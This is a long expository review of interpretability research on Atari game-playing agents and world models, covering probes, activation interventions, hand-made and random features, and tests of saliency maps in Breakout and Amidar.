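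The results with shuffled labels support this explanation. Shuffled labels leave nothing to learn, so a probe with a strong enough penalty on large weights would predict values close to the average and score about 0. A score of −0.5 means the penalty was too weak to stop the probe from fitting noise.

Overfitting could also explain part of DIAMOND's curve. If each encoder stage after the first halves the width and height, as is usual in a U-Net, the first stage outputs 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 values and the bottleneck 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096. With far fewer inputs, a linear probe is less likely to overfit at the bottleneck, whatever the network has learned. Overfitting could also account for the milder dip in Pong, where the background hardly changes. This explanation assumes that the probes received the full maps, which Zhang does not specify. If they received averages over positions instead,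 most of the information about location would have been lost.

Zhang's random model is a poor guide to what training added, because it behaves more like a set of random numbers than like an untrained network. It scored about −1.2 on everything, including the paddle and the game score, which are easy to read from the pixels. An untrained convolutional network should preserve some of that information. In Breakout, the untrained encoder of Anand and colleagues reached an average F1 of 0.51, against 0.17 for guessing the most common value.

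Anand and colleagues' own comparison is better evidence that learning to predict screens makes positions readable. Their encoder trained to predict the next frame scored 0.70 in both games, while the untrained encoder scored 0.51 in Breakout and only 0.17 in Pong.

### Changing IRIS's hidden states

To test whether IRIS uses the positions, Zhang changed its activations while it processed Breakout. Let h be the hidden state after the transformer layer numbered 5, and ŵ the direction of a linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The intervention replaces h with

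h′ = h + α · ŵ,

which moves the probe's reading of, say, the ball's position by an amount proportional to α. Zhang then measured how much the probabilities for the next frame's tokens changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

The correlation between the size of α and the divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations.

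The correlation is weak evidence for that. The divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, when there is no push, so for small pushes it grows roughly in proportion to α², the square of the push's size. If the values of α are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.96 or 0.97. Any direction that affects the output should therefore give a correlation close to the reported one. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show whether the probe directions are special, but Zhang reports none.

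The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang reads as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But the same α can shift the two probes' readings by different distances on the screen. If the paddle probe has larger weights, a push of 40 moves its reading by more pixels.

The divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, not whether the ball moved. A more convincing test would decode the predicted tokens and check whether the ball appears further to the right when the push should move it there. The experiment also doesn't test the choice of action, because Zhang measured predicted tokens and the policy network doesn't receive the transformer's hidden states.

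In a second intervention, Zhang replaced one image token at a time with zeros, an average token or a random one. The order of importance of the 16 tokens was nearly the same with all three replacements. The most important token in Breakout was the top-left one, which covers part of the score and brick area. Replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. Zhang concludes that tokens containing objects matter most. But the reported correlation between a token's effect and its distance from the ball was positive (about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong), which, taken literally, means that tokens farther from the ball tended to matter more.

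### Depth, and the missing relations

In DIAMOND's Breakout results, a linear probe can read the position of a small moving entity only from the deepest part of the network. This contradicts the simplest version of the common account, in which low layers detect entities. However, the overfitting problem limits this evidence, and in IRIS the ball is already readable at the end of the image encoder. Depth also means something different in a U-Net, because its deepest part, the bottleneck, is halfway between an input image and an output image, while the deepest layer of a DQN leads to the action.

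Zhang probed only the positions of single objects and the score, not relations between objects such as the offset, distance or contact between ball and paddle. Subtracting the decoded positions gives an offset, but it may be inaccurate. Suppose the ball's horizontal position in Breakout has a standard deviation of 40 pixels. An R² of 0.85 then leaves a mean squared error of 0.15 × 1,600 = 240. The paddle adds almost no error, so the offset's mean squared error is also about 240. If the player keeps the paddle so close to the ball that the offset has a standard deviation of only 15 pixels, the offset's variance is 225 and its R² is 1 − 240/225 = −0.07. The probe would then locate the ball fairly well but be useless for telling how far the paddle has to move.

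IRIS's attention heads are a natural place to look for relations, because they move information between grid cells. Zhang found that each of the 40 heads concentrates its attention about as much as if it were split equally among 3 to 6 of the 17 tokens. The four most selective heads focus on different regions of the screen. These results fit heads that compare the ball with the paddle, but also heads that each follow one part of the picture.

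### When the predictions go wrong

To predict a rebound, a world model has to handle contact between ball and paddle correctly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested this in DIAMOND and four other world models. They froze each model and let an independently trained player play Pong inside it. Balls and paddles disappeared, balls reversed direction for no reason, and the models mishandled some contacts. In the example from DIAMOND, the player's paddle vanished.

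Lu and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch inside the frozen models. In the real game, DIAMOND's original policy had scored 19.7, but the new one scored −9.6. Scores also dropped sharply for the other four models. The researchers suggest that a world model needs to be accurate only for play similar to the current policy's, because the agent keeps correcting the model with new recordings. Further tests only partly supported this explanation, and each result comes from a single trained agent.

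The ball may also receive too little weight in training because it covers so few pixels. In a separate experiment with fixed recordings, Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's region, and the score of policies trained on DIAMOND's generated screens rose from −9.6 to −1.0. Four of the five models improved, but all five remained far from the maximum score of 21.

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined the same gap in simpler tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They studied three world models that predict their own internal state instead of a screen. Let r(s) be the network's internal state when the true state is s. If action a leads to f(s, a), an accurate model f̂ should satisfy

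f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Predicting from the internal state should give the same result as taking the real step and encoding what follows. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured this agreement over many steps with an R² score. On the cart task, the model TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865 when it received a single image and the true velocities, close to the 878 it earned with the full true state. Yet its agreement after 30 steps was only 5 percent.

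Probes could easily read positions from the internal states, with errors mostly 0 to 7 percent as large as those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocities were harder to read, with errors 3 to 22 percent as large as the control's, and models trained on images did worse than those given the true state. Giving the true velocities to the usual three-frame version of TD-MPC2 raised its agreement after 10 steps from 29.6 to 80.8 percent but hardly changed its reward.

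Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also showed why a position probe can miss such failures. They gave a planner a perfect simulator of the cart and pole, left the state fully readable, and added noise only to the predicted steps. The probes still scored an R² of 1, but the reward fell. Zhang's probes could miss the same kind of failure in IRIS and DIAMOND, because they test what a network encodes about a frame, not how well it predicts the next one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples in simple tasks, not as a claim about all world models, and they did not test Atari games.

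Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered drag, the resistance that slows a moving object, only weakly from the internal states of world models, even though the models' forecasts of how far an object would glide depended systematically on drag. DIAMOND's early stages may therefore help predict where the ball goes even if their R² for the ball is low.

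## Agents with fixed or hand-made features

Probes show what a trained network encodes, but not whether the agent needed to learn it. Researchers have tested this by replacing the learned convolutional layers with fixed alternatives, such as hand-written features or filters with random weights. If the agent still plays well, that level of play doesn't require learned filters. A network with learned filters may still contain ball or submarine detectors, but a similar score isn't evidence that it does.

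### Offsets between colours

Liang and colleagues replaced DQN's whole network with a long list of features φ(s), each either on (1) or off (0), and gave every action a its own weights θₐ:

Q(s, a) = θₐ · φ(s)

The estimate for an action is the sum of its weights for all the features that are on. Training changes only the weights and can't add new features, so the agent can use a fact about two objects together only if the feature list already includes it.

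The team started from an older set of features and extended it in steps:

1. **Colour in a tile.** The program divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles, each 10 pixels wide and 15 high. For every tile and each of the console's 128 colours, one feature is on if the colour appears in the tile. That makes 28,672 features.
2. **Offsets.** For every pair of colours and every displacement in tiles, one feature is on if the two colours appear that far apart anywhere on the screen. The total is now about 6.9 million.
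3. **Offsets across time.** These work in the same way, but one of the two colours comes from the screen five frames earlier. The total is about 20.6 million.
4. **Blobs.** The program joins nearby pixels of the same colour into a blob and records only the tile that contains the blob's centre. The tiles are smaller, at 4 × 7 pixels, and the offsets now connect blobs. This allows about 115 million features, but most never occur, because a Pong frame can contain as few as six blobs.

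Suppose the white ball in Pong covers columns 105 to 106 and rows 70 to 73 of the screen, counting rows from the top. The agent's green paddle covers columns 140 to 143 and rows 100 to 115. The table shows which features these two objects turn on, and what happens if both move down by 30 pixels. Tiles are numbered from zero, column first.

| Features | Ball and paddle as described | Both 30 pixels lower |
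|---|---|---|
| Colour in a tile | White in (10, 4), green in (14, 6) and (14, 7) | White in (10, 6), green in (14, 8) and (14, 9) |
| Offsets | Green 4 tiles right of white and 2 or 3 below it | The same |

The agent should move up in both cases. All the tile features differ between them, so what the agent learns from those features in the first case doesn't carry over to the second. The offset features are the same in both, so if "green two tiles below white" gets a large weight for moving up, that weight applies at every height.

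If the ball was at column 95 five frames ago, a time feature is also on, because white was then one tile to the left of where it is now. This indicates that the ball is moving right. With blobs, a single feature describes the ball and the paddle as a green blob 9 small tiles to the right of a white one and 5 below it. Five of these tiles are 35 pixels high, close to the true vertical offset of 36 pixels.

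### Scores of the linear agents

One of the older feature sets included pairs of colours, but only at fixed places, such as white in one particular tile and green in another. The offset features do not depend on where the pair is on the screen. After 5,000 games of training, this change raised the average score from −19.0 to 4.9 in Pong, from 16.4 to 31.0 in Freeway and from 665 to 1,049 in Seaquest. The offset features beat all four of the older sets in the comparison in 41 of 53 games.

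Liang and colleagues then trained their agents for 200 million frames, as long as the DQN that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. These are average scores over 24 runs, with DQN's published scores for comparison:

| Game | Offsets | Offsets and time | Offsets, time and blobs | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Freeway | 23.8 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 30.3 |
| Enduro | 35 | 208 | 257 | 302 |
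| Frostbite | 1,975 | 2,383 | 3,390 | 328 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 | 1,976 |
| Breakout | 7 | 15 | 47 | 401 |

Better object detection usually helped, but in Asterix, using blobs lowered the score from 8,929 to 4,401, perhaps because the program merged separate objects.

Comparing the linear agents fairly with DQN is hard because Mnih and colleagues trained DQN only once per game and reported the best version of the network from that run. The best of the 24 linear runs beat DQN in 32 of 49 games, and the median run beat it in 21. The median run better reflects typical performance, but the DQN score it is compared with may be inflated. Liang and colleagues conclude that their agent is competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

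These results are good evidence that relative offsets are useful for playing Atari games, because the agents differ only in their features and adding offsets raised their scores in most games. But the results don't show that DQN learns offsets. The team chose features that resemble what DQN's architecture makes possible, and a similar score in Pong doesn't mean that the two agents compute the same thing. DQN could reach its score of 18.9 with units that each respond to a particular arrangement of ball and paddle.

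The games where the scores differ most also suggest that DQN doesn't just learn its own version of these features. In Breakout, DQN scored more than eight times as high as the linear agent. Liang and colleagues suggest that Breakout and Space Invaders require a view of the whole screen, which features for pairs of objects can't give, and that DQN may be better at tracking velocities. In Frostbite, the linear agent scored ten times as high as DQN. If DQN had learned equally good offset features there, something else must have limited its score.

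### A policy with six neurons

The linear agents need millions of features. In *Playing Atari with Six Neurons*, Cuccu, Togelius and Cudré-Mauroux (2018) instead made the part that chooses the action as small as possible. A separate program builds a dictionary of picture parts during training. It takes a whole screen, subtracts what the dictionary can already reproduce, and stores what remains as a new entry. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the first entry was the opening screen, and later ones included lit cubes, the player's figure and an enemy.

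The code for a screen is a list of ones and zeros that records which entries match the screen. A single layer of neurons, one for each possible action, receives this list and its own previous outputs. The most active neuron determines the move. The layer has 6 to 18 neurons, depending on the game, and the largest networks have about 3,000 connections.

Each entry is a picture at a fixed position on the screen, so the code is closer to "figure at this spot" than to "figure two tiles from an enemy". The network has no hidden layer to combine such facts. It could still play some games modestly well, which suggests that this level of play may not require much computation of spatial relations.

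The scores support only limited conclusions. Cuccu and colleagues tested ten games and stopped each after 1,000 frames, or about 17 seconds of play. They compared their agent with other evolved networks, not with DQN. Their agent scored 1,250 in Q*bert, where a much larger evolved network scored 147.5, but only 320 in Seaquest, where the larger network scored 1,390. The team lists Seaquest among the games whose dynamics are difficult for such small networks.

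### Random filters that never learn

Unlike hand-made features, random filters contain none of a designer's knowledge of games beyond what the convolutional architecture provides. In the first of two single-author preprints from 2026, Norton froze the three standard convolutional layers at random weights and trained only the layers above them, using PPO. The first fully connected layer has 64 units, compared with 512 in the standard DQN.

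Some of the agents trained with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's last move instead of carrying out the new one. This makes it hard to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Norton used a repeat probability of up to 0.25 and in some runs raised it gradually as the agent improved.

He counted a unit as active if its average output was above 0.01:

| Game | Active units of 64, random filters | Active units of 64, trained filters |
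|---|---|---|
| Pong, no sticky actions | 3–8 | 58–64 |
| Pong, gradually increasing sticky actions | 5–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders, sticky actions | 42 | 61 |

The preprint's abstract reports one to three units for Pong without sticky actions, but its detailed results for those agents show three to eight. The Pong agents with only one or two active units were trained with sticky actions, and they lost more points than they won.

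Norton directly compared Pong agents with random filters to agents with learned filters, training both under the same gradually increasing sticky actions. Pong scores run from −21 to +21.

| Convolutional filters | Active units | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | +14.1 |
| Random | 7 | +18.4 |
| Random | 11 | +18.7 |
| Trained | 64 | +14.4 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.5 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.6 |

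Two of the three agents with random filters therefore played almost as well as the best agents with learned filters. However, these three are a favourable selection, because only three of about 20 sets of random filters passed an early screening after 10 million steps. Training was also unreliable with learned filters. Only 2 of 14 agents with learned filters reached expert level with the same software.

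### Removing units from the first fully connected layer

When Norton set the active units to zero, the scores of all six Pong agents fell to −21. He takes this as proof that these units carry all the information the agent needs. But zeroing them removes almost all the information the agent gets from the screen, so the score would fall whether the units encoded offsets, positions or memorised arrangements.

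Norton repeated the test throughout training and found a score of −21 from the earliest version he tested, at 5 million steps. He concludes that the small set of necessary units forms before the agent learns to play. The early results can't show this, because two of the three agents scored −21 at that point even with all their units intact.

Setting the inactive units to zero barely changed the scores, so the few active units were enough to achieve them. In Freeway, though, an agent's play did not always depend on its active units. One agent scored 22.0 with its four active units and 21.9 without them, apparently because it had learned to press "up" regardless of the screen. Another agent's score fell from 20.8 to 0 when its five active units were removed.

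The most detailed analysis is of the Pong agent with three active units. Norton links two of them to the choice of action and the third to the expected score. To measure the link to action, he compared how much a unit's average activation differs between moves with how much its activation varies within each move. The ratio was 0.72 and 0.80 for the two action units and 0.01 for the third. The third unit's activation correlated at 0.52 with the agent's estimate of future score.

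These labels are only approximate, because one of the action units had almost the same correlation with the estimate of future score, 0.51. A PPO agent uses that estimate only during training, so if removing the third unit lowered the score by 12 points, that unit must also have influenced the choice of action.

A unit can do this even if its average is the same for every move. Suppose the agent moves up when units A and C are both high or both low, and moves down otherwise. If A and C vary independently and each is high half the time, C is high in half of the "up" moves and half of the "down" moves. C alone therefore can't be used to predict the move, but without C the agent would choose correctly only half the time. The third unit may play a similar role in combination with the other two.

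A small network could recover the agent's estimate from the three units with an R² of 0.993. This is unsurprising, since the agent computes the estimate almost entirely from these units.

### Why so few units stay active

Few units were active for Pong, more for Breakout and the most for Space Invaders, and Norton first took this number as a measure of how complex each game is. Norton withdrew this conclusion in the second preprint because the number depends heavily on the background of the screen.

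Most of a Pong screen is bright and never changes. Random filters pass on this constant part, so the first fully connected layer receives large inputs that hardly vary from one screen to the next. A unit with random starting weights will usually be on for every screen or off for every screen. A unit that is always off outputs zero and receives no training signal, so it stays off. Training can also turn other units off for every screen, because a single update can shift a unit's total input on all screens at once.

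Norton tested this by subtracting the average screen from every Pong screen before passing it to the filters. The game and the random filters were the same, but the number of active units (those on for at least 1 percent of screens) rose from 3–6 to 59–63. One agent plays Pong at expert level with three active units, but the number of active units is a poor measure of how many facts about the game an agent has to represent.

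The subtraction also made learning much faster. All agents with random filters reached a training score of 18 in Pong within 5 million steps, about as fast as agents with trained filters on ordinary screens, whereas none reached it within 50 million steps without the subtraction. Norton cautions that the subtraction also changes the overall size of the layer's inputs, and that most comparisons between agents use one run per set of filters.

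### What random filters preserve

Random, untrained filters can support good play in Pong because the location of a filter's response moves with the ball. The fully connected layer can then learn which move to make for each location.

Another of Norton's tests supports this. In the first preprint, he trained a linear model to predict an expert's moves in Pong from the outputs of the random convolutional layers. The model used 1,091 of the 3,136 outputs and was correct 90.9 percent of the time. He gives no comparison with raw pixels, from which these moves may also be easy to predict. The model could be relying on the ball or on the opponent's paddle, which stays at nearly the same height as the ball.

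So at least in Pong, random filters keep enough information about position for the later layers to act on. A researcher who finds the ball's position in the convolutional layers of a trained agent can't assume that training put it there, even if the agent clearly uses it. This weakens the common account's claim that these layers learn to represent entities, but not its description of where information about entities first becomes available.

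### The case for learned filters

In Breakout, agents with random filters scored lower than those with trained filters, especially with sticky actions. Without sticky actions, three agents with random filters scored 221, 303 and 351, compared with 388 for an agent with trained filters. When Norton tested the same agents with sticky actions, those with random filters fell to 130, 26 and 26, while the other still scored 298. That agent had an advantage because it had trained with sticky actions, but three other agents with random filters that had also trained with them, under the gradual schedule, reached only 49 to 63. Subtracting the average screen still left average scores during training about 200 to 230 points below those with trained filters.

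*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) suggests a reason. In an example scene from Breakout, a random encoder mostly highlighted the bricks, while a fully trained agent's encoder focused near the ball. This is only one scene, but it fits the scores, since the bricks cover far more of the screen than the ball and matter less for moving the paddle. The paper also found that frozen encoders could beat ordinary training in three of four Atari games if they were first trained on game frames without rewards. The weakness in Breakout therefore seems to come from the random weights rather than from freezing.

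*Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings* (2021) reports that attention maps in two Atari games changed mainly during the first fifth of training. It proposes freezing the encoder after that and, citing earlier work, calls a random encoder "ineffective". Norton's results in Pong are an exception, although on ordinary screens his agents needed at least 8.9 times as many steps as an agent with trained filters to reach an average score of zero.

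Some of the benefit of training convolutional layers in Pong may have little to do with detecting objects. Norton found that early in training, these layers reduced the constant part of their output relative to the part that varies. Subtracting the average screen from the input does something similar by hand, and it removed most of the difference in learning speed between agents with trained and random filters. In single runs, agents with trained filters still learned faster when both received the altered screens. Training the filters therefore probably contributed something more, but learning speed doesn't show whether that was better ball detection.

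Success with random filters does not show what another network has learned. An agent can play Pong with random filters, but a different agent may still have learned filters that pick out the ball far more clearly. Training may also have produced the Seaquest filter that follows the submarine, even if a random filter would have been good enough to play the game.

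## Saliency maps and their tests in Breakout and Amidar

Saliency maps are the usual tool for finding out what a particular trained network relies on. Researchers have read them as evidence that a Breakout agent detects a tunnel through the bricks, relates the ball to it and aims for it. This would fit the common account, in which spatial relations guide actions. Another group tested such interpretations by deriving predictions from them and altering the game, and the maps mostly did not change as predicted.

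### How to make a map

The simplest method uses gradients. Let f(x) be one of the network's outputs for the screen x, such as the estimated score of an action. The saliency of pixel i is the size of ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with that pixel's brightness. This is quick to compute, but Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. They attribute this to the fact that changing the screen in the direction of the gradient tends to produce unrealistic images.

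Their alternative is to blur a small part of the screen and measure how much the outputs change. If I is the current frame, A a blurred copy of it and M a mask with values between 0 and 1, the altered frame is, pixel by pixel,

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A · M.

The mask is a soft spot around the position (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Let π(I) be the list of the network's raw outputs for the actions, before it converts them to probabilities. The saliency of the position is

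S(i, j) = ½ · ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖².

Suppose blurring the ball changes the outputs for three actions from (2, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 2). The saliency at the ball is then ½ · (1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The team repeats this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 pixel frame.

Their agents have an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the future score and is used only during training. Applying the same formula to the critic's estimate gives a second map. Neither map can mark the middle of an evenly coloured area, because blurring that part of the image doesn't change it. Empty space therefore stays unmarked even if the agent's choice depends on that space being empty.

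Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a third method, relevance propagation. It starts from an output and divides it among the units of the layer below, according to how much each contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to unit j, calculated as unit i's activation times the weight between them. For Atari agents, the team counted only positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units in the layer below contribute 3 and 1 to it, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. The procedure continues down to the pixels, whose relevances add up to the original output.

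Black pixels have the value zero and would receive no relevance if it were distributed according to pixel values, so in the lowest layer the team distributed it in proportion to the squared weights instead. The black background can then receive relevance. But each filter's relevance now spreads over its patch in the same way regardless of what the patch contains, so a bright spot on the map shows only roughly where its cause is.

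### What the maps showed in Breakout

The agent entered what Greydanus and colleagues call a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, although they had expected likely places for a tunnel to be salient from early in the game. In their example, the critic's map was fairly dark before digging began. Twenty frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames.

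However, this map is the critic's, and it shows that the expected score depends on the left end of the wall, which is reasonable because a tunnel brings points. The actor's map came to focus on the ball and the paddle during training. The actor and the critic share every layer except the outputs, so the actor could use the same information, but the critic's map doesn't show that it does.

Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a standard DQN through a game:

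| Phase of the game | Where the relevance was |
|---|---|
| Start | Almost all on the ball, with a weak, even layer around the bricks; on the paddle only briefly, when the ball came down close to it |
| After the ball hit the third row and doubled its speed | On the ball and the left end of the wall, where the agent was digging |
| Tunnel open | In a cloud above the wall, even while the ball was below it |

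They think the cloud clearly reveals the agent's strategy of keeping the ball above the bricks. But the map divides up the estimated score of the chosen action, and they also found that the estimates for different actions are nearly equal unless a falling ball needs a response. Most of that score is therefore the same for every action, so the cloud may show why the agent expects many points rather than why it chooses left over right.

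The maps also depend on the method used to make them. In the team's gradient maps of the same agents, the tunnel received no saliency, and the area around the ball received more than the ball did. They explain that a gradient marks where the ball would have to be to change the estimate most. They prefer relevance maps because these are clearer, which may be a good reason to use them but doesn't establish which map is right about the tunnel.

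They also trained a network without the hidden fully connected layer, so that its outputs were weighted sums of the last convolutional layer. It learned to follow the ball with the paddle but missed about one ball in four. Relevance never shifted to the tunnel, although it did during the training of the standard network. We would expect this if the hidden layer relates the ball to the tunnel, but the network's size or poor play could also explain it. The smaller network has about 12,500 weights above its convolutional layers, compared with 1.6 million in the standard one, and an agent that plays badly has fewer chances to learn the value of an open tunnel.

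### Moving the tunnel

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. In one of the claims, Zahavy and colleagues say that their Seaquest agent mistook a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could refute a claim about "misunderstanding", though one could at least compare how often the agent shoots at divers and at enemies.

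"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes a standard form for claims based on saliency maps, in which certain things are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, and this results in a certain behaviour. One such claim about Breakout is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. If this is right, saliency should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

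To test this, the team used Toybox, a re-creation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's state. The game then draws the altered screen, whereas a blur produces a screen that could never occur in play. The team used A2C to train agents with the standard convolutional layers.

In one test, they mirrored the brick pattern from left to right. In another, they also mirrored the ball and paddle, which kept the relative positions of all three the same except for the change of side. The saliency around the tunnel should have been mirrored too, but it wasn't in either test. When they shifted the bricks sideways, saliency on the tunnel weakened for shifts to the left and strengthened for shifts to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they then moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, but the saliency pattern still did not follow the tunnel.

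So the prediction failed, and Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency depends heavily on location. This is evidence against a general tunnel detector, but the network could still have learned to detect tunnels on one side only, because its fully connected layer has separate weights for each location. The team also presented only example maps and plots, without a summary statistic. They measured saliency and did not test whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel.

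### Changing the score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man in that the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The player's figure was almost always salient. The displayed score was often just as salient, which surprised the team. They suggest that the agent may use the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so if the agent follows the same path each time, the score could indicate how far along it is.

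The team changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of 50 games for each change. They correlated the difference in reward from normal play with the difference in saliency on the score. They made one set of saliency maps by blurring and another by object masking, which covers an object with the background colour and measures the change in the network's outputs.

| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object masking | Correlation, blurring |
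|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Random number up to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 |

All four changes lowered the reward, mostly because the agent died early, and the two that made the score jump around lowered it most. Saliency on the score hardly changed. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four object-masking correlations is significant, but three are significant by the p-values in their table. All four are weak. Even in the strongest, one difference accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in the other. Some of that may be an artefact, because the team set saliency to zero after an agent died.

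The interpretation was therefore partly right, since the maps marked the score as important and altering the score did harm the agent's play. But the strength of the saliency did not indicate how the agent would behave.

### Moving the enemies

The last test concerns a true spatial relation, the distance between the player and an enemy. Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The team first measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. If this interpretation is right, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

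| Enemy | Object masking, ordinary play | Object masking, enemy moved | Blurring, ordinary play | Blurring, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

(For enemy 2, the published value in the first column is −0.298, with a p-value of 0.35. A correlation that large would be highly significant with 1,000 frames, while −0.03 gives exactly this p-value, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.)

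With object masking, only enemy 4 showed the expected pattern in ordinary play, and the pattern disappeared when the team moved the enemy. Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for blurring. I think this understates their data, because all five enemies show a weak correlation in the expected direction during ordinary play, though it remained for only one of them after the intervention. In ordinary play, closeness probably correlates with something else, such as the player's position on the board.

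The result is also some evidence that the agent did not flee from near enemies and ignore far ones. If it had, masking a near enemy should have changed its outputs more than masking a far one. Together with the agent's dependence on the score, the result would fit an agent that has memorised a route. The team did not report whether the agent steered away from the enemies they had moved.

### Why a map cannot show a relation

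Even a perfectly accurate saliency map would leave the relation half of the common account open. Suppose a network's output depends only on whether the ball is heading left or right and whether the tunnel is on the left or the right. Here are two possible networks:

| Ball heading | Tunnel | Additive output | Joint output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0 |
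| Right | Right | 0 | 1 |

Only the joint network encodes a relation between the ball and the tunnel, because it gives one point if the ball is heading for the tunnel. The additive network gives one point for a ball heading left and one for a tunnel on the left, whether or not the two match.

We can measure saliency by switching one object at a time to the other side. In both networks, on all four screens, switching either object changes the output by 1, so each object has a saliency of ½ · 1² = ½ and the two networks have identical maps. To tell the networks apart, we have to switch both objects together. Doing this from the first row lowers the additive output from 2 to 0 but leaves the joint output at 1.

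Gradient maps and relevance propagation have the same problem. Gradients can be identical whether two inputs contribute separately or jointly. For example, x + y and x · y both have a gradient of 1 for each variable at x = y = 1. Relevance propagation divides the whole output among single pixels. If part of the output exists only because two objects are in a certain arrangement, each object receives a share, but the map doesn't show that the arrangement mattered.

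Many maps together can sometimes suggest a relation, for instance if an enemy's saliency rises whenever the player comes near. The enemy test in Amidar looked for such a pattern. A more direct test would compare the effect of blurring two places at once with that of blurring each alone, but neither Greydanus and colleagues nor Atrey and colleagues report doing this.

### The case for saliency maps

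In some cases, a saliency map has correctly identified what a network relied on. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that showed an expert's most likely move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hints. Both kinds of agent played at least as well as the human baseline and looked alike in play, but their maps clearly differed in all three games. The maps also helped nonexperts. When 31 students watched videos of two Breakout agents, 11 chose the control agent as the more robust one before seeing the maps, and 18 chose it with the maps.

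Maier and colleagues object that Greydanus's team verified a map only in this case, and that the team had added the important feature themselves. The feature was also in a single place on the screen, which is what a saliency map is suited to find.

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that maps reveal in one game what might take many games to notice from play alone. Their example is a Video Pinball agent that scored by nudging the table, and whose maps showed no relevance on the flippers. They also confirmed one reading of a map by altering images, though in a program that classifies photographs. Its maps for horses were brightest on a copyright tag. Removing the tag from a horse picture weakened the classification, and adding it to a picture of a car made the program classify the picture as a horse. Atrey and colleagues don't dispute that maps are useful for finding hypotheses, but they object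 to treating the maps as tests of those hypotheses.

The most thorough recent reply is by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the relevance on each object over 50 screens instead of interpreting single maps, and compare the totals between groups of agents that receive the same screens. Any general bias of the saliency method towards large or bright objects should affect all groups alike. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: DQN, QR-DQN (a variant that estimates a range of future scores), A2C and PPO.

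In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 percent of the relevance in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. This suggests that changing the bricks should harm DQN and QR-DQN agents more. The team recoloured the bricks and measured the change in reward as a share of normal reward, where −1 means complete failure. The change was nearly −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents and near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and score display had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Three other saliency methods also showed that DQN and QR-DQN agents rely heavily on the bricks.

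This prediction held, which is better evidence than a striking saliency map of one frame. But the test concerns how much the bricks matter as a whole. Recolouring them leaves every gap in the wall where it was, so the test can't show whether an agent relates the ball to a tunnel. A collapse in performance also shows only that the new colours disrupted the network, not what it normally uses the bricks for.

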